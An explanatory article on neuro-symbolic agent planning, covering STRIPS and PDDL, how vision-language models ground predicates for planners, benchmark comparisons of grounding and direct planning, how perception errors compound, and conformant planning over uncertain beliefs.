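# Neuro-symbolic grounding for agent planning: from noisy perception to plans that can be checked

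## Objects, predicates, actions and plans

Neuro-symbolic planning combines two kinds of program in an agent, such as a household robot. A neural network turns camera images or text into simple statements like "the apple is inside the fridge". A symbolic planner then applies fixed logical rules to those statements to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. This approach is appealing because a person or another program can check the plan line by line before the agent acts. But the check takes the network's statements as given, so if the network mislabels a tomato as an apple, the robot can follow a provably correct plan for fetching the apple and bring the tomato instead. How much a proof about symbols establishes about the world is therefore an open question for any such agent, and stating it precisely requires a few terms.

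### An apple in a closed fridge

A robot with one gripper stands at a kitchen table. It has to put an apple on the table, and the apple is in a closed fridge across the room.

The *objects* in this little world are the apple, the fridge and the table. (There is only one robot, so it needs no name.) A *predicate* is a property or relation that holds or fails for given objects. Six are enough here:

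- at(x): the robot stands at x
- inside(x, y): x is inside y
- on(x, y): x is on top of y
- is-open(x): the door of x is open
- holding(x): the robot's gripper holds x
- hand-free: the gripper is empty (this one takes no objects)

With its variables unfilled, inside(x, y) is neither true nor false. Put particular objects in the slots and the result, inside(apple, fridge), is a *fact*, which logicians call a ground atom. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. The initial state has three:

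at(table), inside(apple, fridge), hand-free

That list doesn't include is-open(fridge), so a planner treats the fridge door as shut. It does so under the *closed-world assumption*, a convention that any fact not listed as true is false. This keeps the list short. Suppose only the apple can go inside or on top of things, only the fridge has a door and an inside, only the table can have things on it, and the robot can stand only at the fridge or the table. Then there are seven possible facts, of which three are true. In a kitchen with twenty loose items and ten containers, inside(x, y) alone has two hundred possible facts, and at most twenty can be true at once if each item sits in one container.

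An *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the robot may take it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. The *action model* lists the preconditions and effects of every action.

| Action | Preconditions | Facts removed | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(x, y) | at(x) | at(x) | at(y) |
| open(x) | at(x), hand-free | none | is-open(x) |
| pick(x, y) | at(y), is-open(y), inside(x, y), hand-free | inside(x, y), hand-free | holding(x) |
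| place(x, y) | at(y), holding(x) | holding(x) | on(x, y), hand-free |

The *goal* is on(apple, table). Any state that contains this fact will do, whatever else is in it.

To work out what an action does, check that all its preconditions are in the current state, remove the deleted facts, then add the new ones. Everything else carries over. In symbols, if s is the current state and a the action, the next state is

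s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s,

where pre(a), del(a) and add(a) are the three right-hand columns of the table. The order matters in odd cases. The pointless action goto(table, table) deletes at(table) and then restores it. Done the other way round, the rule would leave the robot standing nowhere.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and it is *valid* if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes. To solve the problem, it must also finish in a state where the goal holds. This one does both:

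| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | at(table), inside(apple, fridge), hand-free |
| 1 | goto(table, fridge) | at(fridge), inside(apple, fridge), hand-free |
| 2 | open(fridge) | at(fridge), inside(apple, fridge), hand-free, is-open(fridge) |
| 3 | pick(apple, fridge) | at(fridge), is-open(fridge), holding(apple) |
| 4 | goto(fridge, table) | at(table), is-open(fridge), holding(apple) |
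| 5 | place(apple, table) | at(table), is-open(fridge), on(apple, table), hand-free |

The robot has left the fridge open. This is not a fault under the definitions, because the goal includes no condition on the door. A user who wants the door shut has to add that to the goal, but then no plan exists, because the table of actions has no "close".

Without step 2, the state after goto(table, fridge) is at(fridge), inside(apple, fridge), hand-free. The next action, pick(apple, fridge), needs is-open(fridge), which is missing from the state, so the plan fails at its second action. A few lines of code can detect this failure without a robot or camera, and can report the missing fact so that the planner or a person can repair the plan.

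But suppose the initial list wrongly included is-open(fridge). Every symbolic step would still be computed correctly, and the four-action plan without "open" would pass every test, but the robot would drive its gripper into a shut door.

### Shakey, STRIPS and PDDL

The rule of removing and adding facts comes from work at the Stanford Research Institute, which built a wheeled robot called Shakey between 1966 and 1972. Shakey had a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, and it pushed large boxes between rooms. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes the robot's planner, a program of the same name, using two actions much like those above. In push(k, m, n), the robot pushes object k from place m to place n. The precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. The action's "delete list" contains those two facts, and its "add list" contains the facts that both are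 at n.

They adopted this format because of the frame problem. An earlier planner by Cordell Green did everything by proving theorems. As Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained in an earlier note also titled *STRIPS*, Green had to write special axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, for instance that objects stay where they are while the robot moves. After each simulated move, the program might have to prove again that a box was still in its place. STRIPS lists only what an action changes and assumes that everything else stays the same, so in the kitchen example nobody had to state that the apple remains in the fridge while the robot crosses the room.

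STRIPS finds its plans largely by working back from the goal. On the apple problem, the search would go roughly as follows. The fact on(apple, table) is not in the initial state, but place(apple, table) would make it true, so that action's preconditions become new goals. One of them is holding(apple), which pick(apple, fridge) would achieve. That action needs is-open(fridge), which open(fridge) would achieve, but the robot must be at the fridge first. The initial state allows goto(table, fridge), so the program can start applying actions forwards from there.

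The 1971 system had richer states than the kitchen example. They were collections of arbitrary formulas in first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists", and a theorem prover checked whether a precondition followed from them. Shakey's model could therefore hold a statement such as "box2 is either in room K2 or room K4", as Nilsson (1984) recorded in *Shakey the Robot*. A plain list of true facts under the closed-world assumption cannot express this uncertainty, and leaving both facts out would make both false.

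In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) wrote that they had assumed that only one action happens at a time, that actions are effectively instantaneous, and that nothing changes except through the planned actions. They also called their answer to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and noted that a satisfactory formal account took many years. Most planning research still built on the STRIPS format.

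Fikes and Nilsson also distinguished an action in the plan from an action in the room. STRIPS applies an "operator" to a list of formulas, while a separate routine turns the wheels. The operator's predicted result differed from the actual result often enough that Shakey needed a program to monitor execution. After each step, this monitor checked the facts that the rest of the plan still depended on. In the apple example, those facts after step 3 are at(fridge) and holding(apple). The plan can continue if the fridge door swings shut at that point, but not if the apple drops. However, the monitor took the sensor reports as given, and Fikes and Nilsson made no provision for cases where the fact is true but the sensor is wrong.

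By the 1990s many research groups had planners, each with its own notation. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, defined a common one for a planning competition, and the Planning Domain Definition Language is still the standard. They wanted it to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates and what its actions do, and deliberately left out any advice on how to search. A *domain* file holds the predicates and actions. A *problem* file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal, so that one domain can serve many problems. In PDDL the action pick looks like this, with question marks before the variables and a type after each dash:

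```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?x - movable ?y - container)
  :precondition (and (at ?y) (is-open ?y)
                     (inside ?x ?y) (hand-free))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (inside ?x ?y))
               (not (hand-free))))
```

The problem file then needs little more than this:

```
(:init (at table) (inside apple fridge) (hand-free))
(:goal (on apple table))
```

PDDL has no delete list. Instead, an effect removes a fact by putting "not" in front of it, and facts that the effect does not mention stay as they were. The closed-world assumption is the default, and a domain has to declare the :open-world requirement to switch it off. PDDL also allows effects that depend on the situation, which the four-row table above cannot express. In the manual's example, moving a briefcase moves everything inside it, including a paycheck that the owner wants to keep at home.

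### Where the facts come from

In classical planning, a person types in the starting facts, such as the three in the kitchen problem. Shakey's experimenters entered statements at a teletype with the command ASSERT, and could use REPLACE to record that a closed door was now open. The robot had a few vision routines that located objects, but the team had decided at the outset against extensive research on visual pattern recognition. They instead arranged the surroundings to suit the camera, building plain boxes and wedges, painting them red, grey or white, and using lighting that almost eliminated shadows.

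That leaves the symbols without any meaning of their own. If we replace "apple" with "k3" and "inside" with "p7" throughout the files, the planner returns the same five steps with the names changed. Only the human reader connects the word to the fruit. In the cognitive science paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more Chinese. Harnad thought that picking out the things symbols refer to is most of what needs explaining. He therefore thought the usual reply, that one need only connect the symbol system to cameras and other sensors "in the right way", badly underestimated the job.

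Harnad's own proposal was a hybrid in which neural networks would learn which features of the sensory input reliably distinguish members of a category, such as horses, from everything easily confused with them. The names of these categories would be the elementary symbols, and longer descriptions would combine those names. Today's neuro-symbolic agents follow part of this proposal by using neural networks to tie symbols to images. But Harnad did not want a self-contained symbolic module with perception attached at the edge, and a PDDL planner fed by a neural network is very nearly that. The separation is useful for checking plans because the rules for updating states stay the same whichever network supplies the facts. However, those rules can't be used to detect that a fact came from a misread image.

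*Grounding* has two meanings here. Planning researchers call an action "grounded" once particular objects have replaced its variables, as when pick(x, y) becomes pick(apple, fridge). The sense that matters for an agent with a camera goes back to Harnad, where grounding means deciding from observations which facts are true and which real object each symbol names.

How hard that is depends first on what the agent can see. An environment is *fully observable* if the current observation determines every fact in the state, as a clear picture of a few coloured blocks on a table does. It is *partially observable* if some facts are out of view. The apple problem is partially observable because the camera shows only a shut fridge door from the table, and inside(apple, fridge) can't be read from that image. The agent has to get the fact from memory, from a person, or by going to look. If it lists only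 what it sees, the closed-world assumption makes every unseen fact false, and the planner correctly reports that no plan exists from that state.

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "visual planning" for planning when the agent gets an image instead of the state a classical planner would get. The benchmark compares two ways of using a *vision-language model* (VLM), a neural network that gives text answers about images.

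In the role they call *VLM-as-grounder*, the VLM supplies facts and a conventional planner chooses the actions. A template turns each possible fact into a yes-no question, so that is-open(fridge) becomes something like "Is the fridge open?". The answers form the initial state from which the planner computes a plan. The system asks the VLM whether the preconditions hold before each action and whether the effects hold after it. If an answer differs from what the action model predicts, the system asks the VLM about the whole state again and makes a new plan. For the apple, this would take 7 questions at the start and 21 along the way if the camera could see everything. VLMs do get such questions wrong, so each one is a chance of error. In the benchmark's partially observable household tasks, the researchers ask the VLM only about what is in view, and the simulator fills in hidden facts, such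 as the contents of a closed fridge, when they are needed.

As a *VLM-as-planner*, the same model receives the image, the goal in words and a list of available actions, and returns either the next action or a whole plan. If it returns a whole plan, the system carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and has the model plan again. The model can use what it learned about kitchens from its training text, such as the need to open a fridge before reaching into it, without anyone having written this down as a precondition. But it doesn't produce a list of facts as it plans. If it leaves out "open", there is no state in which to check is-open(fridge), so the mistake is discovered when the gripper hits the door.

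## From images and text to true-or-false facts

To give a planner its list of facts, an agent has to find the objects, keep track of which is which as the camera moves, and decide which predicates hold for which objects. In the kitchen, the agent gets the names apple, fridge and table from the first two tasks and the fact inside(apple, fridge) from the third.

### Keeping track of objects

Suppose a robot sees a mug on the counter, turns to the sink, and turns back. A detector that handles each picture separately reports "mug" twice, which doesn't show whether the kitchen has one mug or two. If there is only one but the software gives the second sighting a new name, the state contains a mug-1 whose facts are never updated again and a mug-2 with no history. A planner with the goal of washing every mug would then send the robot to find a second mug that doesn't exist.

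The usual remedy in robotics is *perceptual anchoring*, which goes back to work by Coradeschi and Saffiotti in 2000. An *anchor*, in the definition that *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring* (2020) uses, is a record with a time and a permanent identifier such as apple-4. It ties that symbol to the sensor data from one physical object. *Learning from Implicit Information in Natural Language Instructions for Robotic Manipulations* (2019) describes a typical procedure, which runs on every frame from a camera that also measures depth:

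1. Cut out each patch of data that seems to come from a single object.
2. Measure its attributes, such as the position of its centre and a histogram of its colours.
3. Compare these with the existing anchors. If one matches, extend it to the present moment, and otherwise start a new one.

With this, some predicates need almost no extra work. *Semantic Relational Object Tracking* (2019) links colour words to peaks in the colour histogram, so red(mug-1) is true if the mug's histogram has the peaks for "red". The third step is harder. One research group trained a classifier for it on pairs of objects that people had labelled "same" or "different". But if two identical mugs swap places while the camera points elsewhere, matching them by appearance and position gives the wrong answer.

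Tracking objects that go out of view requires extra rules. *Maintaining a Reliable World Model using Action-aware Perceptual Anchoring* (Liang, Choi and Kwok, 2021) adds a layer of rules on top of an object detector so that an object keeps its anchor when the detector no longer finds it. One such rule might be that whatever is inside a box moves with it. The system outperformed earlier models of object permanence on 1,371 videos in which the task is to locate a "snitch" that other objects can cover.

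Newer systems get their object names from a VLM. In *TiPToP* (2026), a single query to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 returns labelled boxes around the objects and turns the instruction into a logical goal. For "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", the VLM picked the two correct packets from among several other snacks and assigned one to each tray. A second network then traces the outline of each boxed object, and depth data supplies its shape and position. Every later step uses the bindings between names and objects from the first query, including any wrong ones.

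### Ways to decide a predicate

The oldest method is a hand-written geometric test. For instance, on(x, y) could be true if the bottom of x is within a centimetre of the top of y and the centre of x lies above y. A simulator stores every position exactly, so such tests are accurate enough there to serve as ground truth. *VoLo* (2026), a system for long manipulation tasks, computes facts like "the lime is in the serving bowl" from the simulator's physics and compares a VLM's answers with them. A real camera gives only estimated positions, though, and a one-centimetre rule that works for mugs may fail for a folded towel.

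A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using a hand-written rule. A network sees many pictures labelled for one predicate, such as "drawer open" or "drawer closed", and learns to tell them apart. Neither method is very robust. Migimatsu, Lian and colleagues, in *Symbolic State Estimation with Predicates for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks*, call hand-written tests brittle and predictions from small datasets noisy. Zang, Tang and colleagues (2025) write in *SAGE* that recognisers built for object states may also fail on objects and actions outside their training, and that general VLMs often struggle to track changes in an object's physical state in a video.

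A *scene graph* represents all the relations together, with each object as a node and each relation as a labelled arrow. For example, inside(apple, fridge) becomes an arrow labelled "inside" from apple to fridge. If the labels are the planner's own predicates, the list of arrows is a symbolic state. Early systems built these graphs from colour and depth images with a fixed set of object classes. Large image-text models have since removed that limit, as the survey *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025) describes. However, an open vocabulary can produce labels the planner can't use, such as "leaning against" when none of its actions involve leaning.

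The fourth method is to ask a VLM. *S3E* (Azran, Goshen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this as a replacement for hand-built estimators. It is convenient because a new predicate needs only a new question, with no training data or geometry.

### One question per fact

In ViPlan, the benchmark by Merler and colleagues, the template for holding turns holding(bowl) into "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the one for clear, which says that a block has nothing on top of it, asks whether the block is the topmost of its column. S3E goes a step further and has a language model write the questions. (The VLM also gives "yes" and "no" a probability each, which a planner can use in place of the flat answer, but most systems discard it.)

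The number of questions depends mainly on each predicate's *arity*, the number of objects it takes. With n objects, a predicate of arity k has nᵏ possible facts. Ten objects give ten facts for is-open(x), a hundred for on(x, y) and a thousand for a three-place predicate such as between(x, y, z). Assigning types to objects reduces these counts, since is-open(x) then applies only to containers. But with ViPlan's household predicates, a scene with eight movable objects and two containers still has 218 possible facts, excluding relations between an object and itself. Two predicates, ontop and nextto, account for 180 of them.

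S3E runs a query for every combination at every step, which Merler and colleagues consider unscalable. Their system runs the full set of queries only at the start and when something unexpected happens. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), a VLM takes an image or a text description, along with a few worked examples, and lists the objects and the true facts in one structured answer instead of answering separate queries.

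Accuracy is a misleading measure because most possible facts are false. In the kitchen with twenty loose items, for example, at most twenty of the two hundred possible inside(x, y) facts are true, so a program that always answers "no" is right at least 90% of the time. In ViPlan, the model DeepSeek-VL2 had a similar, strong bias towards "no". It answered 88% of the questions correctly on the medium and hard block tasks without completing any of those tasks.

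### Grounding against direct planning

ViPlan tests VLM-as-grounder and VLM-as-planner on 75 tasks in each of two domains, split equally into simple, medium and hard. In Blocksworld, the agent rearranges coloured blocks stacked in columns, and one image shows all the blocks. In the household domain, tasks include sorting books and packing food, and the camera shows only part of a simulated home. Merler and colleagues screened 21 open-source VLMs in both roles and ran the full benchmark on the best five, which had 27 to 78 billion parameters.

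An earlier study of five household tasks reported a large advantage for grounding, but only its grounding system could replan when an action failed. In ViPlan, the direct planner can replan too. Both methods also receive the same privileged information about things out of view, the grounder as facts from the simulator and the direct planner as sentences. When a scene contains several identical objects, the picture shows labelled boxes such as "book_1" and "book_2". Neither method therefore has to explore or do much work to tell objects apart, so the benchmark mainly tests the second job, deciding which predicates are true.

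| Average success of the five models | Simple | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, VLM-as-grounder | 67% | 47% | 24% | 46% |
| Blocksworld, VLM-as-planner | 22% | 6% | 1% | 9% |
| Household, VLM-as-grounder | 11% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Household, VLM-as-planner | 58% | 27% | 18% | 34% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. As a plain grounder in Blocksworld, InternVL3.5 38B solved 83% of the tasks and Gemma 3 27B solved 7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Merler and colleagues ran for reference, also showed the reversal between domains. It solved 69% of the Blocksworld tasks as a grounder and 13% as a planner, but 5% of the household tasks as a grounder and 55% as a planner.

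Direct planning may do so much better in the household domain because it depends little on the images. Merler and colleagues replaced every picture with a blank image and ran InternVL3.5 38B again. Used as a grounder, the model then solved no tasks in either domain. Used as a planner, it dropped from 16% to 4% in Blocksworld but stayed at 24% in the household domain, where it rose from 44% to 64% on the simple tasks and fell from 20% to zero on the hard ones. With 25 tasks per level, each of these last two changes is only five tasks, and the test covered a single model. Still, the text (the goal, the list of actions, and the information about hidden objects) and general knowledge of houses evidently accounted for much of the planner's success.

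The grounder can't fall back on such knowledge, and its household answers were poor. These are GPT-5.2's accuracies for each predicate:

| Predicate | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| holding | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| inside | 67% | 94% | 88% |
| ontop | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| nextto | 52% | 64% | 73% |
| open | 59% | 53% | 53% |
| reachable | 49% | 42% | 63% |

All seven household actions have `reachable` or its negation as a precondition, so every household plan depends on a fact that GPT-5.2 gets right about half the time. The figures may somewhat understate accuracy, because they count every question in an episode and an agent stuck on one misjudged action keeps asking about it. In Blocksworld, the stronger models were nearly perfect on `left`, `right` and `on`, and had real difficulty only with `clear`.

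Some of the difficulty in the household domain comes from what the predicates mean. A block is either on another block or it isn't, but people can disagree about whether a cup is "next to" a plate, and the simulator decides this by a rule that can't be seen in the image. Also, when the robot goes to one object, the action model marks every other object as out of reach, except the contents of an open container. If two books are side by side, a VLM could reasonably say that both are within reach, and the system would then record a conflict.

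*Chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, gave no consistent benefit. Grounders moved from 47% to 44% in Blocksworld and from 4% to 6% in the household. Models that write a whole plan fell from 39% to 23% in the household. One of the five, Qwen3-VL 32B, sometimes hit its output limit because it repeated itself, but quadrupling the limit raised the average only to 26%. But GPT-4.1's score as a planner on simple Blocksworld tasks rose from 24% to 84% with written reasoning, so the averages don't rule out a gain for some models on some tasks.

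Direct planners can also benefit from facts, provided the facts are right. *See, Symbolize, Act* (Baghel and Chopra, 2026) tested three VLMs in Atari games, a first-person shooter and a simulated home. All three chose better actions when they were given the true symbolic description of the scene along with the picture.

### How errors add up

An episode in ViPlan can need up to 120 answers. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, all 120 are right with probability p¹²⁰. At 99% accuracy, this probability is 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30, so about seven in ten episodes of that length contain at least one error. The probability of an error-free episode is about 0.89 at 99.9% accuracy and about 0.002 at 95%. For it to reach 0.5, accuracy must be about 99.4%.

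Errors also compound in shorter tasks. *PLanAR* (2026) tested eight VLMs on real robots that sorted fruit, blocks, toys and tools, and examined each part of the system separately. With the cloud-based models, most failures came from locating objects and checking the results of actions, because the robot repeats those steps throughout a trial. Understanding the instruction was seldom the main problem. By the paper's calculation, six checks at 90% accuracy each leave a 53% chance of finishing the task.

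Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Glare on a fridge door can spoil every answer about the fridge. ViPlan also runs its VLMs at a setting that makes their output repeatable, so asking the same question about the same picture again repeats any mistake. Azran and Keren (*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, 2026) assume independence to keep their calculations manageable, but say that this assumption is "likely violated in practice".

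Majority voting is a popular way to reduce errors in a VLM's answers. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) puts each question to the VLM in five different wordings and takes the majority answer. If each wording were right 90% of the time independently, the majority would be right 99.1% of the time. But the answers may not be independent, because all five wordings refer to the same image, and rephrasing can't reveal what is behind a cereal box. The system therefore also checks whether the view is good enough, and looks for a better viewpoint if it isn't.

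Not every error matters for planning. ViPlan's Blocksworld includes questions about which columns are to the left or right of others, but its only action, moving a block, never uses this information. On the hard tasks, with six blocks and four columns, these relations make up 24 of the 84 possible facts (again excluding relations of a thing to itself). The answers count toward average accuracy but can't affect whether a plan works. A wrong answer about whether a block is clear, however, affects a precondition of every move.

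This probably explains some odd results on the hard block tasks. InternVL3.5 38B and Qwen3-VL 8B both answered 98% of the questions correctly, but InternVL3.5 solved 60% of the tasks and Qwen3-VL solved 4%. If errors were independent, both models would get all 84 starting facts right about 18% of the time.

Azran and Keren measured the accuracy of whole states as well as single facts. They built each state from the most likely value of each fact according to GPT-4.1. The whole state was correct in 79% of scenes with photorealistic blocks, 52% of scenes in a household simulator where some facts are hidden, and 28% of scenes with groceries on tables. In a separate planning experiment with the groceries, plans made from the most likely state reached the goal about 71% of the time. With the blocks, only 17% of plans succeeded, perhaps because the planning problems were harder. So neither the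 accuracy of single facts nor that of whole states reliably predicts how often plans will work.

### A false "no" and a false "yes"

Misjudging whether a precondition holds can block a possible action or allow an impossible one. Merler and colleagues found both errors in their failed episodes.

In one Blocksworld episode, the agent needed to move the orange block. The block was free to move, but the VLM returned a false "no" for whether it was the topmost block in its column. The planner then couldn't find a plan from the recorded state to the goal, although the goal was still reachable in the actual scene, and the episode ended.

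In a household episode, the goal was to open two windows, and one was already open. The VLM judged it closed, which wrongly satisfied the precondition of the action open. The simulator rejected the action, the system asked its questions again, and the same mistaken answer produced the same plan. The agent can go on like this indefinitely. (The VLM's literal answer here was "no", to the question of whether the window was open. What makes it a false "yes" is its effect on the precondition.)

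Some methods in the benchmark remind the VLM of its earlier answers and tell it that something went wrong, but this barely changed the success rates. Actions that fail by chance seem to be much less of a problem. When Merler and colleagues made one Blocksworld action in ten fail at random, the grounders did about as well as before, since the check after each action can catch a failure.

In a simulator, the two errors are about equally serious, because an impossible action has no effect. A real robot that mistakes a shut fridge door for an open one will hit it, while one that makes the opposite mistake will stop or waste a step. A cautious builder might therefore prefer a VLM that errs towards "no" on preconditions, and models do differ in this. *VISOR* (2026) used a GPT and a Gemini model to judge whether robots had done their tasks correctly. GPT had higher *precision* (its positive verdicts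 were more often right), while Gemini had higher *recall* (it missed fewer of the positive cases). On one task, GPT's precision was 0.775 but its recall was only 0.541.

### Writing the whole problem file

A VLM can also write the complete PDDL problem file and leave the planning to a conventional program. He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call this "VLM-as-formalizer" in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*. They tested it with GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B, giving both models the domain file.

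Their tests, unlike ViPlan's, made the models find and name the objects themselves. One set has 102 problems with real blocks, and the plans average twelve steps. For each problem, the model gets four photographs from a camera on a robot arm, with blur, odd colours and blocks hiding one another. It has to work out that the red block in one photograph is the same block as the red one in another. A second set has 150 household tasks with about four to six simulated views each, chosen so that together they show every object the plan needs.

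He et al. compared five ways for a VLM to produce the PDDL file. It could write the file directly, or first describe the scene in prose or as a scene graph. It could also find the objects and then judge which possible facts were true, either all at once or one at a time. Every file was valid PDDL, and on every test set all five methods beat a baseline in which the VLM wrote the plan itself without PDDL. Judging facts one at a time, which is close to what S3E and ViPlan do, was the weakest of the five. GPT-5.2 did about as well or better when it wrote the file directly, while the weaker Qwen model did better when it described the scene first.

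The files left out true facts more often than they included false ones. For one of GPT-5.2's methods, 89% of the starting facts in the files were correct, but the files contained only 80% of the facts they should have. A typical case is a single block on the table. The planner needs both ontable(x) and clear(x), but the VLM often writes only one. Under the closed-world assumption, the omission has the same effect as a false "no", so the planner can't pick up the block.

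The omissions also cluster, which is further evidence against treating errors as independent. In one example, the method that starts with a prose description got a stack of three blocks entirely right and a neighbouring stack entirely wrong. For the same kind of scene, the scene-graph method listed every block on the table but missed many of the facts about which blocks were on top of others.

He and colleagues suggest that a file with all the true facts and some false ones may still yield a plan, though a less efficient one. That can happen, but if the file falsely includes is-open(fridge), the planner omits the step of opening the fridge, and the shorter plan fails because the door is closed.

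Identifying the relations between objects was still the main bottleneck for Qwen3-VL-235B. GPT-5.2 had largely overcome this problem, and its starting facts were about as accurate as its goals, though the household scenes with many views remained difficult.

The household result from He and colleagues seems to contradict ViPlan's, where direct planning won easily, but differences in set-up could explain this. ViPlan's direct planner sees the outcome of each action and can correct itself, while He and colleagues' baseline has to write the whole plan at once, in at most 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). Their pictures also together show everything relevant, whereas ViPlan's grounder has to judge from the robot's current view whether objects are reachable or open. In these experiments, symbolic planning does well when the pictures show all the relevant facts and the direct planner gets one attempt,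 and badly when the view is partial and the direct planner can learn from its failures.

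## Planning with uncertain facts

A VLM's "yes" can mean a probability of 95% or 60%, and a list of true facts doesn't record which. In Azran and Keren's example, a robot is putting groceries into a fridge, and the VLM gives a 60% probability that the top shelf is clear and a 95% probability that the bottom shelf is. Both are above one half, so both facts go into the state as true, and the planner can choose the top shelf because it is easier to reach. If the probabilities are right, the robot then has a 40% chance of pushing the milk into something hidden, such as a glass jar, compared with 5% on the bottom shelf.

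The VLM already computes these probabilities, so most of the extra computation goes into planning with them. A classical planner starts from one state, but twenty uncertain facts allow 2²⁰ possible states, which is over a million.

### From token probabilities to a belief

An agent can account for uncertainty by planning for several likely states at once. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) presents RoVLaP (Robust Vision-Language Planning), a system that does this with existing planners.

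Like ViPlan's grounder, RoVLaP queries the VLM once per fact, but it allows three answers: true, false, and null for too little evidence. It then uses the VLM's probability for each answer. If null is the most likely, the fact gets a probability of 0.5. Otherwise, the system ignores null and rescales the other two to sum to 1. With 0.56 for true, 0.14 for false and 0.30 for null, the fact's probability is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8. The null option matters because VLMs train mostly on questions about things that are in the picture, so there is no reason to expect an even split between true and false for a bowl that is out of view.

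After each action the robot takes a new image, and the system combines the new probability p with its existing belief b by adding their log-odds:

logit(b′) = logit(b) + logit(p), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

This is equivalent to multiplying odds. A belief of 0.5 has odds of 1, and an answer of 0.8 has odds of 4, so the belief moves to 0.8. A second answer of 0.8 raises the odds to 16 and the belief to 16/17, or about 0.94. If the second answer is 0.2 instead, the belief returns to 0.5. A null answer has odds of 1, so it leaves the belief unchanged.

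To get from facts to whole states, RoVLaP treats the facts as independent. The probability of a state is a product with one factor per fact: b if the fact is true in that state, and 1 − b if it is false. The system then sets every impossible state to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the belief is 0.7 for inside(apple, fridge) and 0.4 for on(apple, table):

| Where the apple is | Product | After ruling out "both" |
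|---|---|---|
| in the fridge only | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| on the table only | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| neither (the robot holds it, say) | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| both | 0.28 | 0 |

Nobody has to write such constraints by hand if the planner Fast Downward can extract them from the PDDL files.

### One plan for several states

The user picks a threshold θ, and the system collects the fewest states whose probabilities add up to at least θ. It starts from the state where each fact has its likelier value, flips one fact at a time, and always takes the likeliest state it hasn't examined, skipping any that break a constraint. Flipping a fact away from its likelier value can only lower the product of the facts' probabilities, so the search finds states from most to least likely and can stop once their total reaches θ. Azran and Keren tested essentially the same search with ten seconds per problem. Listing every state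 never worked beyond 24 uncertain facts, while the search solved problems with up to 45 at θ = 0.9. In the worst case, constraints can still make the search exponentially slow.

A *conformant* planner then looks for one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the set. In one household task, the robot has to put a bowl in the sink, and the bowl may be in a closed cabinet. RoVLaP's plan goes to the cabinet, opens it, goes to the bowl, picks it up and takes it to the sink. If the bowl was never in the cabinet, the first two actions are unnecessary, but the robot still succeeds.

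Some of these plans depend on how the action model treats an action that has nothing to act on. Suppose an object near the gripper makes it unclear whether the robot already holds a book that belongs on a shelf. A workable plan is to go to the shelf, put the book down, go to the book, pick it up, return to the shelf and put it down again. If the hand was empty at the start, the first "put down" does nothing. RoVLaP's model permits this because holding the book is a condition on the effect of place-on and not a precondition of the action. Under the kitchen model, where place requires holding(x), the same plan would be invalid from the empty-handed state. (The plan that Azran and colleagues print for this case leaves out the trips to the shelf. Their own action model marks the shelf as out of reach once the robot goes to the book, so the printed plan would fail a check.)

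Sometimes no single plan works from every state in the set. RoVLaP then lowers θ until it finds a plan, so a user who sets θ to 0.9 may get a plan that covers much less.

During execution, three events make the system plan again:

- The plan has become improbable. RoVLaP carries its set of states forward through the actions taken so far, and new images have pushed their total probability below θ.
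- The next action is unsafe, meaning that its preconditions fail in at least one state in the set.
- The plan has run out and the belief that the goal holds is still below θ.

A VLM's answers can change sharply between two images, so a robot that replans at every mismatch, as ViPlan's grounder does, might spend nearly all its time replanning.

### When the set contains the true state

The conformant plan works from the true state if that state is in the set and the action model is right. RoVLaP's Theorem 5 shows that the true state is in the set if it breaks no constraint and the sum of the errors over all facts, δ, is less than θ. A fact's error is the distance between its believed probability and the truth (1 if the fact is true, 0 if it is false).

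The proof starts from the true state's probability before rescaling, which is the product of (1 − error) over all facts and is at least 1 − δ. Ruling out impossible states and rescaling can only raise this probability. The states outside the set have a total probability of at most 1 − θ. If the true state were among them, 1 − δ would be at most 1 − θ, which contradicts δ < θ.

Suppose three facts are all true, with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, no constraints, and θ = 0.7. The errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so δ = 0.6 and the theorem applies. The true state has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The next most likely state, in which the third fact is false, has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. Together they reach 0.72, so the set needs only these two states.

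If the third belief drops to 0.1, the errors sum to 1.2 and the theorem no longer applies. The most likely state now has only the third fact false, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The next has the second and third facts false, with probability 0.162. Together they reach 0.81, so the search stops before including the true state, which has a probability of only 0.072. The planner will find a plan that provably works from both states in the set, but the proof does not cover the true state. Raising θ to 0.9 would include the true state, but if the third belief were 0.01, even θ = 0.98 would not.

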